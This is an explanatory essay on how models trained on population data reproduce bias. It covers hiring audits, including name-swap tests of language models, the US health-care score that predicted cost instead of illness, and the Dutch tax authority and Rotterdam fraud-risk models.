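# Why opaque AI systems trained on population data repeat bias, and why the harm is often seen only after wide use

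## How models learn from records about people, and what counts as bias

Algorithmic bias usually means that a computer system works less well for some groups of people than for others, or makes less favourable decisions about them, in a way that people judge unfair or the law forbids. Much of the concern is about systems trained on population data, meaning records, images or text from large numbers of people, such as medical bills, benefit files, police photographs, job applications and web pages. Hospitals, employers and public agencies use these systems to rank and sort people, sometimes millions of them.

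Critics make three claims about opaque AI systems trained on population data. The first is that these systems repeat the inequalities in the data. The second is that opacity, meaning that people cannot tell why a system gave its output, makes the bias hard to find. The third is that the harm comes to light only after wide use, when it has already affected many people. Each is a factual claim that could be wrong in a given case. A model might narrow a gap that human decision-makers had left wide. An outsider might find a bias with a simple test and no access to the code, or a developer might catch it before launch. Judging whether the claims hold in a given case requires some knowledge of how a model produces its outputs and which differences between groups should count as bias.

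### Training on past records

A developer who wants a model to predict something about people starts with examples, each describing one past case. An example has inputs (for a job applicant, perhaps years of experience, test results and postcode) and a label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict (say, whether the employer hired that person). The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. A very simple one would be:

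score = b + w₁ × experience + w₂ × test result

This formula has three adjustable numbers, while a large model has billions. Training starts with arbitrary values for these numbers. The computer calculates a score for each example, measures how far the score is from the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the average error. It repeats this many thousands of times. A common measure of error is the squared difference between score and label. Minimising it pushes the model's score for any set of inputs towards the average outcome of the people in the records who had those inputs.

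This procedure doesn't check whether the recorded outcome was right. If past managers turned down good applicants from one group, training treats those rejections as correct answers, and a model that reproduces them counts as accurate. Testing the model on records held back from training doesn't reveal the problem, because the same managers made those decisions too. The recorded outcome can also be a poor measure of what the developer cares about, as when a health-care score predicts cost instead of illness.

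A model can be biased even if none of its training labels are unfair. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose 950 of 1,000 examples come from a majority and 50 from a minority, and the model is wrong about 2% of the majority and 20% of the minority. Its overall error rate is only 2.9%, so the high error rate for the minority is easy to miss.

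Deleting race or sex from a model's inputs to reduce bias removes less information than one might expect, because other inputs act as proxies, or variables that stand in for the deleted ones. In a hypothetical set of 200 past applicants, 100 belong to group A and 100 to group B. Eighty As and 20 Bs live in the north, and 20 As and 80 Bs live in the south. Employers hired 50% of the As and 30% of the Bs in each district, so district had no effect of its own on hiring. They hired 46 of the 100 northerners (40 As and 6 Bs) and 34 of the 100 southerners (10 As and 24 Bs). A model trained on district alone, with the group column deleted, therefore predicts a 46% chance of being hired for anyone from the north and 34% for anyone from the south.

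The average prediction is 43.6% for the As and 36.4% for the Bs, so deleting the column has narrowed the gap from 20 points to about 7. But much depends on how the employer uses the scores. If it interviews the 100 applicants with the highest scores, it interviews every northerner and no southerner, which means 80 As and 20 Bs. That is more lopsided than the human decisions in the training data. Adding more proxies, such as school or first name, would bring the predictions back towards the original 20-point gap.

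Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and predicts each word (or fragment of a word) from the words before it. The next word is the label, so nobody has to write labels by hand. The model can reduce its error by learning any regularity in the text, including regularities about which sorts of people hold which jobs. Post-training then adjusts the same weights towards behaviour the developer wants, using examples of good answers and ratings that people or other models give to the model's own answers.

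There is some evidence that post-training has counteracted patterns from pretraining. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, approved applicants with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Every model released in 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. The researchers think changes in post-training explain the reversal. That is plausible, but they tested only finished models, and only one from 2023, so they could not observe the effect of post-training directly. Their results still count against the simplest version of the claim that models repeat bias, in which the direction of a model's bias follows directly from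 the text it was trained on.

### When a difference counts as bias

A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups. For example, if a warehouse hires nobody shorter than 175 centimetres, far fewer women than men will qualify, and anyone with the hiring figures can confirm this. Whether the rule is unfair depends on whether the job needs tall people or whether shorter people could do it with a stepladder, and people who agree on the figures can still disagree about that.

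Whether the rule is unlawful depends on the country. In US employment law, an employer that treats applicants differently because of their race or sex engages in disparate treatment. A rule that mentions neither can also break the law, whatever the employer intended, if it has an adverse impact, which is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. Federal guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) class a procedure with adverse impact as discrimination "unless justified". The employer can try to justify it as a business necessity. Even then, according to HR-Guide's online guide *EEO*, applicants can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its legitimate needs with less impact. *Title VII and AI* (2023), from the EEOC, the US agency that enforces these rules, discussed how they may apply to selection tools that use AI.

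Four measures often come up in disputes of this kind. A selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. In the two-district example, past employers hired 30 of 100 Bs, a selection rate of 30%. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, which for the employers' decisions is 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The employers' ratio is below that threshold, and the ratio for the model's interview list is much lower still, at 20% ÷ 80% = 0.25.

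The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb based on the ratio between two groups' selection rates, so a gap of two percentage points fails when the rates are 4% and 2% but passes easily when they are 52% and 50%. The rule also doesn't account for sample size. A ratio of 0.6 at a small firm may be due to chance, and a gap in a very large sample can pass even when it is almost certainly not due to chance.

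Selection rates suit decisions that give people something they want. For systems that flag people for investigation, or return them as a match in a search, a more useful measure is often the false positive rate, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by all the people who should not have been flagged. If a benefits office flags 50 of 1,000 honest claimants as possible frauds, the rate is 5%. An overall rate can hide a disparity between groups. If 300 of the honest claimants belong to a minority and 30 of them were flagged, the rate for that minority is 10%, while the rate for the other 700, of whom 20 were flagged, is just under 3%. The false positive rate is also different from the share of flagged people who are innocent. If the office also flagged ten real frauds, 50 of the 60 people flagged were innocent, even though the false positive rate was only 5%.

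### Why people cannot see the reasons

Calculating any of these numbers requires data, and finding the cause of a disparity requires more. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguished three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as credit scores and search engines. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Most people lack the technical literacy to read code or statistics. A machine-learning model can also be so complex that even full disclosure would not let anyone understand why it produced a given output. The output depends on many weights set by an optimisation procedure, and those weights need not correspond to steps in human reasoning.

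These obstacles fall differently on the person whom a decision affects, the organisation that buys the system and an auditor who examines it.

| Source of opacity | Affected person | Buyer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | May not know that a score exists, let alone what went into it | Sees the scores and the sales material, often not the training data | Cannot run the model or count outcomes unless the owner agrees or a court or regulator orders it |
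| Lack of technical literacy | Cannot make use of the code or the statistics, even with copies in hand | Cannot judge the vendor's claims or tell which tests to ask for | Seldom a problem, though a statistician may misread the workplace or clinic behind the data |
| Complexity | Gets no usable reason, and so has nothing specific to contest | Cannot tell whether a score rests on sensible factors | Can measure outcomes by group, but cannot read the cause off the weights |

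A model's complexity does little to stop an auditor from measuring a disparity, because the auditor only needs to submit inputs and record the outputs. In a paired test, the auditor submits two inputs that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. If the decisions differ consistently over many pairs, the attribute is causing the difference, whatever the mechanism. Secrecy is a more serious barrier, because an owner who refuses access can prevent the test.

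### How human recruiters compare

Long before language models existed, economists used paired tests to study human recruiters, whose decision process can't be inspected directly. The best baseline for large US employers comes from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022). Between October 2019 and April 2021, the researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 companies, nearly all of them in the Fortune 500 or owned by firms that are. They picked up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent most vacancies four pairs of applications. In each pair, they randomly assigned one applicant a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of the people who have it belong to one race. A computer also chose work histories, schools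 and other details at random, so that only chance could link them to race. The researchers then monitored the phone lines and mailboxes for responses for 30 days.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The experiment measured only first contact for entry-level jobs, not what happens at interviews or in more senior jobs.

Later papers quote the racial gap as either 2.1 or 1.6 percentage points. The headline result of the original article is 2.1, the average difference over all the applications after adjustment for the other randomised details. Gao and colleagues use 1.6, which they describe as the gap within employers after adjustment for employer and occupation, but the original article gives no estimate of that description. In the article, 1.6 is the gap for a reference applicant who has a male name, is under 40, and has no associate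 degree and none of the optional details such as clubs or pronouns. In the online appendix, it is the average across firms in a version of the statistical model that allows some firms to favour Black applicants. The better figure to compare with a language model's average gap is 2.1. Gao and colleagues present GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points as larger than the human gap, but it is almost exactly the same size when compared with 2.1.

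A gap of 2.1 points gives an impact ratio of 23.0 ÷ 25.1, or 0.92, which is well above the 0.80 required by the four-fifths rule. But so large a difference is very unlikely to arise by chance, and the Civil Rights Act has no threshold below which an employer may treat people differently by race.

The racial gap also varied widely between employers, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the fifth with the smallest for under 5%. They identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected about one of those to be a mistake. The 23 included six of the eight car dealers and car-service firms in the study. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some employers favoured men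 and others favoured women, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so an audit that pooled all 108 companies would have missed the sex discrimination.

In a follow-up study, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), Kline, Rose and Walters graded 97 of the companies and published their names. Nine firms got the worst grade in the ranking that accounts for industry. On average, these firms contacted white applicants 23% more often than Black applicants, an impact ratio of about 0.81, so on average they would still have passed the four-fifths rule. The researchers add that their grades are not a legal assessment of any company.

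The follow-up also contains a real example of a proxy. To test their method, the researchers sorted first names only by how often employers had replied to each one. The names fell into two groups that strongly predicted race. Deleting the race column from a file of callbacks therefore doesn't remove the information about race if the file still includes first names.

Some of these decisions may already have involved software. Eighty-three of the 108 companies ran their job sites through an outside provider, and such providers often advertise automated screening. The racial gap varied little between providers, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The 2022 article concludes that the platforms explain only 0.1% of the variation between firms, but this looks like a decimal-point error, because the standard deviations it reports imply about 10%. Screening software may therefore have played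 some part, though a far smaller one than the differences between employers.

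## A US health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness

Kline and colleagues could see which applicants an employer contacted, but not how it chose them. People who study commercial scoring systems usually face the same limit, because the sellers keep the details secret. But *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in October 2019 by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a health-care score for which the researchers had data on the inputs, the outputs and the patients' later health.

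US hospitals and insurers used the score to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer places to the patients who would benefit most. Because hospitals cannot observe that benefit in advance, they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and buy a score to predict need.

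The study took place at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the patient's doctor some background from the records and asked whether the patient would benefit. By industry estimates, all tools of this type together covered roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Far fewer people could have lost a place, since only about 1.3% of patients at this hospital were in the programme.

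### How a good cost forecast understated need

The label was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The article doesn't give the maker's reason for leaving race out, but doing so is a common precaution against disparate treatment.

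Sicker people usually cost more, but spending is an imperfect proxy for illness because it also depends on how much care a person gets. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis.

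All of these patients were insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. The researchers suggest other causes, including difficulties with transport, work and child care, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. They cite an experiment in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor. Their own data don't show how much each cause contributes.

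Two hypothetical patients, Ann and Beth, show how this affects the score. They have the same four chronic conditions. Ann sees her specialists regularly, and her care cost $12,000 last year. Beth can't easily take time off work and misses appointments, so hers cost $7,000. Suppose that training has produced this formula:

predicted cost = $1,000 + 0.5 × last year's cost + $1,000 × number of conditions

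The prediction is $11,000 for Ann and $8,500 for Beth. If the programme takes everyone with a prediction of at least $10,000, Ann gets a nurse and Beth doesn't. Beth will probably go on missing appointments, so her bills may well come to about $8,500, and the forecast will count as correct. She would need a fifth condition to get the help that Ann gets with four. If that condition added $1,000 to her yearly bills, her prediction would be $1,000 + $4,000 + $5,000 = $10,000, just enough to qualify.

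### The size of the gap

At the cut-off, the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The main sample had 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients, with data from 2013 to 2015.

Those counts come from recorded diagnoses, which can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, so the researchers also compared test results and vital signs. Black patients' systolic (upper) blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than that of white patients with the same score. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. They also had worse kidney function, higher cholesterol and more severe anaemia.

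To estimate how many places this gap affected, the researchers simulated a score without it. They repeatedly swapped a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure measures the size of the disparity, but a corrected product is unlikely to reach it. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which isn't available when a model makes its prediction. It also replaced white patients only with Black patients, never with sicker white patients who had also missed the cut-off.

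A second experiment gives a better idea of what a different label could do. The researchers trained three models of their own in the same way, without race, and changed only the label. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The researchers then ran each model on patients held back from training and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

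| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, but that group then accounted for 12.1% of the hospital's spending, down from 16.5%.

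Doctors reviewed many of the patients and could have corrected the score, but they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say doctors "redress a small part" of the bias, but in their own test, this difference could have been due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

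### Why ordinary checks missed it

A standard check on a risk score is calibration, which means that people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome. To test for bias, one compares the groups:

average outcome of Black patients with score R = average outcome of white patients with score R

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar health-care costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black and white patients with the same score differed greatly in how ill they were.

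A score that matches later costs in both groups cannot also match illness in both if the groups get different amounts of care for the same illness. Suppose each extra condition adds k dollars to a person's costs, and one group costs d dollars less at every level of illness. When members of the two groups have the same predicted cost, those in the lower-cost group have d ÷ k more conditions. A more accurate cost forecast would not close that gap. Adding race as an input would also have changed little, because the scores already matched later costs in both groups.

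The industry also judged these algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a 2016 evaluation in which the Society of Actuaries used this measure to test the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026), which discusses AI in actuarial work, points out that the score was for managing patients' health, not for pricing insurance. A cost forecast can suit an insurer setting premiums but still be the wrong way to find people who need a nurse.

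The bias appears only when one compares patients who are equally ill, so simpler comparisons would also have been misleading. Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients on average ($8,442 against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores, because they were considerably sicker. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients above the cut-off, so white patients were selected at only about 0.63 times the rate of Black patients. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule from employment law, which flags ratios below 0.8, would have concluded that the score might be unfair to white patients.

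### Whether opacity was the obstacle

To find the disparity, the researchers needed the scores and each patient's race, along with an independent measure of the patient's health. They did not need to read the model's weights, so the complexity that Burrell describes did not prevent the finding. To explain the disparity, they also needed to know the model's inputs and the label it was trained to predict, and they knew both. They had no contact with the maker until they had finished the analysis.

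Patients had none of this, and many would not have known that such a score existed. The hospital held both the scores and the health records, so it could have plotted illness against score for each race itself. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that gaps in knowledge explain why nobody did: developers may not have realised how unequal access would affect a cost label, compliance staff may not have known how to audit for it, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment. This is a plausible guess, but it isn't based on interviews with the people involved.

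Secrecy was a real barrier for outside researchers, who seldom get such data. But the main causes of the problem were public knowledge. The industry openly used cost as its target, and researchers had known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Someone who put those facts together could have predicted the bias before any hospital used the score, but researchers discovered it only after the score was in use nationwide.

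### The data or the choice of target

Accounts of the case differ on where the fault lay. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* treats it as evidence that training data can be a source of bias. Obermeyer and colleagues emphasize the label, and the experiment with three models supports them, because using a different label from the same patients' records greatly changed which patients ranked highest. The cost records were accurate, but it was a mistake to use them as a measure of illness.

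There was some reason to predict cost, since one aim of these programmes is to save money and a patient who is about to become very expensive may be a good candidate. But evidence reviewed by Obermeyer and colleagues suggests that the programmes mostly prevent emergencies and increase some other costs, such as primary care. A hospital that cared only about money therefore had reason to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost. In the experiment, predicting avoidable cost captured more of the avoidable spending than predicting total cost did, and it also raised the Black share of the top group by about half.

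Replacing cost with diagnoses can still leave some of the original bias in place, because a count of recorded conditions misses illness that no doctor has diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis in medical data.

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) tested a way to avoid this problem for diabetes by comparing a model trained on recorded diagnoses with one trained on blood-test results. Each model flagged 10% of the participants without a recorded diagnosis for testing. Among non-white participants whose blood tests showed undiagnosed diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses flagged 32% and the model trained on blood tests flagged 89%. The results for white participants did not change.

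Most of the improvement came from testing many more non-white people, and little came from better prediction of which of them were ill. The second model selected 74% of the non-white participants for testing, up from 26% with the first. About 3% of those selected had diabetes, compared with 2.6% of all non-white participants. The extra testing may still be a good use of tests, because undiagnosed diabetes was almost four times as common among non-white participants as among white participants. The study also found that the measured label helped other groups. For anaemia, it nearly doubled the share of cases found among men, from 12% to 23%.

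### The maker's response and the rules since

Obermeyer and colleagues studied one product at one hospital, but after they contacted the product's maker, which the article doesn't name, it repeated their analysis on its own national data. Among 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to build such changes into a later version. The test used stored data, so it didn't measure any change in the care patients received.

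For a time, US rules required more disclosure about tools of this kind. From January 2025, certified health-record software that included a predictive tool had to provide 31 pieces of information about it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included the tool's purpose, training data, validation, performance and known risks. In its *HTI-1 Final Rule*, ONC, the federal office that sets the certification standards, called the requirements the first of their kind. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

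In October 2026 the same office finalised a rule that eliminates these "model cards", according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Most of the rule's changes take effect in late December 2026, 60 days after publication, and a few on January 1, 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The office argues that the wider package will reduce the burden on developers and give hospitals more choice. In a letter about the proposed rule, the California Attorney General (2026) had compared the cards to nutrition labels.

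A hospital could have learned from a card that the cost score predicted spending and that its maker had checked it against spending. The hospital would still have had to ask whether spending was the right target, and then compare illness by race in its own records. The requirement also applied only to tools supplied with certified software, so a score bought separately might not have had a card.

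A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health-care providers that receive federal money from discriminating through patient-care decision tools. These providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age and certain other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The cost score might have come under this duty because it used age and sex, but a hospital checking its inputs would have found nothing about race. A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. The rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

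Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race discrimination in federally funded programmes, now offers less protection against unintended bias. In July 2026, HHS, the US health department, removed liability for disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only as part of the evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, notes that a 2001 Supreme Court decision already prevented individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI. The change therefore mainly affects what the department can enforce. The cost score would be difficult to challenge under the new standard, because its maker had left race out and the bias seems to have been inadvertent.

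## Dutch fraud scores trained on earlier investigations

Agencies that try to predict benefit fraud know whether a claim was correct only if somebody checked it, and they check only a small share. They therefore have no label for most claims, whereas the makers of the US cost score had a yearly total of bills for every patient in the hospital's records. Two Dutch systems were trained on such partly labelled records. The national tax authority used a model to pick which rent and childcare benefit claims its staff should check, and the city of Rotterdam used another to rank people on welfare by their risk of fraud.

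The tax authority's model contributed to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that many could not afford. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was biased, but much of the harm to the families had other causes.

### How the tax authority picked claims

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, which makes fraud possible. In one case, a gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

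The authority began using its "risk classification model" in April 2013, at about the time of that case. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, describes the procedure. Once a month, before payments went out, the model gave each claim a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained an error. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2.

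The authority's staff had built the model from examples of correct and incorrect claims, mostly from earlier manual checks. Training gave the most weight to the indicators that best separated the two sets. For example, if claims from applicants who lived far from the nursery had often contained errors, the model might raise the score of anyone who lived more than 10 kilometres away. Other indicators included income, debts, number of children and whether the applicant had a partner.

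One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though a person with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry said it included the indicator because of the Bulgarian case and because, in the experience of staff, people without Dutch nationality made more mistakes on the forms. So developers chose this input deliberately, unlike the makers of the health-care score, who had left race out.

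An official analysis from April 2022, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, used averages for 2015 to 2019 to compare all recipients' childcare claims with those that the model selected and staff then checked.

| | Selected for a check | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Has Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |

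By these percentages, applicants without Dutch nationality were about six times as likely to be checked as those with it. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in risk. For instance, people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, so an error in their claims can cause a larger overpayment. The analysis couldn't isolate the effect of nationality, because the indicators interacted and their weights kept changing.

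The authority removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018. In one month of 2019, people without Dutch nationality still made up 21.2% of the 1,000 highest scores, against 4.5% of the other claims. As in the example of the two districts, other inputs carried much of the same information. One likely proxy was the age of a person's citizen service number, which the authority had included to estimate how long someone had lived in the country. The median age of the number was 2 years among the selected childcare claimants and 28 years among all recipients.

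In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) judged the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful in its report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. It called the practice discriminatory because the tax authority had no objective justification for it and could have used less intrusive means. The government later pointed out that the regulator had not found that officials stopped anyone's benefit because of nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) responds that this misses the point, because people with equal entitlement already faced unequal odds of a check before any official opened the file. That seems right, but it does not show how much harm the extra checks did.

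### How small mistakes became large debts

An official who received a selected claim saw neither the score nor the reason for it. The official checked the whole claim against the legal requirements and, if something seemed wrong, wrote to the family for documents. The review could delay payment on a new claim by several months. The ministry said that payments on an existing claim continued at the old amount, but any increase had to wait.

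The large debts came from how the authority then reclaimed the money. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own share, was enough for the authority to claim back everything it had paid. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,500 a year, of which the state pays €12,000 and the parents owe €500. If the parents pay €100 too little, they have to return the full €12,000 under this rule. A richer family with the same costs would have less to pay back because its subsidy would be smaller.

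Under a second rule, the authority automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" for parents it had marked as fraudsters if they owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. These parents could not repay in instalments, so the family in the example would have had to find €12,000 at once.

None of this required a model. The tax authority also had to show that its anti-fraud work recovered enough money to pay for itself, which rewarded officials for large claims, fair or not. Staff themselves searched for suspects by nationality. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

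The best attempt to separate the model's effect from the officials' is *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits agency, which had by then split from the tax authority. Staff who had never handled the model's selections went through 2,400 files, half selected by the model and half from other checks. For childcare, the comparison files belonged to people whom the authority had checked because they received large amounts. Two professors reviewed the design and the results.

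The two sets of childcare files looked much alike. Among 500 people selected by the model, 146 were recognised victims of the scandal, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group. These counts exclude a further 100 files in each group that the researchers picked because they belonged to victims. But officials more often marked people from the model's list for manual checks of all their later changes, 233 of 600 compared with 186 of 600. The comparison for rent benefit failed because people in that group had just been through another check and officials often asked them for nothing.

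So being selected by the model probably didn't make officials treat people more harshly. But the study compared one kind of check with another. It didn't examine whether the model had selected the right people, or how those checked only because of their score would have fared without a check. A high score put those people into a process that could ruin a family over a small mistake.

The model selected nearly 93,000 claims from just over 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom were later recognized as victims. Since 19,000 parents had received compensation by June 2021, the model selected fewer than a third of all victims, unless many more are missing from the incomplete records for 2013. Some of the 5,500 may have been harmed through a different check.

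A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the families had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and its findings led the cabinet to resign. A second parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice"), in February 2024. It criticised the model, finding that the authority had used statistically irrelevant indicators, had not corrected for bias and had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

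The model appeared successful because officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the selected claims. But in the 2024 study's childcare sample, 221 of the 448 families who were asked for documents sent back nothing or too little. Officials sent a reminder to only 71 of them, although the law required one before payments could stop. Some families may have been fully entitled to the money and only failed to answer a letter. When the authority used such cases as new training examples, the label "incorrect" partly meant "did not send the papers". This made it a poor label for fraud and likely to count against people who read Dutch badly.

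### Rotterdam's ranking of people on welfare

The tax authority never released its model. The ministry told parliament that it couldn't provide an IT system as a readable document, and sent more than seventy related files instead. Rotterdam disclosed more, and Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom working with the magazine WIRED, obtained and examined the city's model.

Rotterdam had used the model since 2017, with the help of the consulting firm Accenture. Each year it ranked about 30,000 people, and the city investigated roughly the top 1,000. The city could request bank statements or send inspectors to people's homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes and went through laundry to see who lived there. Small errors led to cuts, demands for repayment or the loss of the benefit.

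According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the model had 315 inputs, ranging from age and district to caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree checked up to nine conditions, such as whether the person was a woman, and produced a number based on the results. Each new tree was trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The model added up the numbers from 500 trees and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

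To find out what raised a score, the reporters made two copies of the training data, real records that the city had accidentally left in the code of a web page. They set everyone's sex to male in one copy and female in the other, left everything else unchanged, and scored both. Records marked female were 1.25 times as likely as those marked male to score in the highest tenth.

Language had a larger effect. When the reporters set everyone's Dutch to poor, about 2.2 times as many people reached the top tenth as when they set everyone's Dutch to good. The inputs did not include race, ethnicity or place of birth, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which republished the WIRED story. But about 20 inputs concerned language, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin.

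For some traits, such as parenthood, most of the difference came from other inputs. Parents appeared in the top tenth at 1.7 times their share of the data, but when the reporters changed only parenthood, the figure for parents with one child was 1.09. Traits could have large effects in combination, and a profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to reach the top tenth as one of a single Dutch man.

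These results show what raised a score, but not that the scores were wrong. The city withheld the labels, so Braun and colleagues couldn't test whether women or parents with high scores had broken the rules more often. If they had, the developers would have intended the model to rank them higher.

There are other reasons to distrust the model. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than picking people at random. A random sample had found that about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, so if the evaluation means that 50% more of the model's checks found a violation, about 32 of every 100 people it selected would have broken one. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people scored higher, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative set of the same size would have contained about 880.

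### Fraud is recorded only where someone looked

The shortage of young people in the data is an example of a wider problem called selective labels. Only people whom somebody decided to check have labels, and that decision affects what the model learns.

Suppose that two groups, the Reds and the Blues, have 1,000 members each, and that 10% of each group have broken the rules. Investigators check 800 Reds and 200 Blues, chosen at random within each group. They find 80 cases among the Reds and 20 among the Blues. If the developers treat everyone else as honest, the rate that the model learns for each group is

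recorded rate = share checked × rate among those checked

which comes to 0.8 × 10% = 8% for the Reds and 0.2 × 10% = 2% for the Blues. The Reds look four times as dishonest, purely because investigators checked four times as many of them.

Leaving unchecked people out of the training data solves this. The data then contains 80 cases among 800 Reds and 20 among 200 people in the other group, a rate of 10% in both. Checking more Reds doesn't distort these rates, as long as the checks within each group were random.

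If they were not, the error can return in another form. Suppose investigators still choose the 800 Reds at random but find the 200 Blues through anonymous tips, and the tips are accurate enough that 60 of those 200 have broken the rules. The model then learns a rate of 10% for the Reds and 30% for the Blues, although the true rates are still the same.

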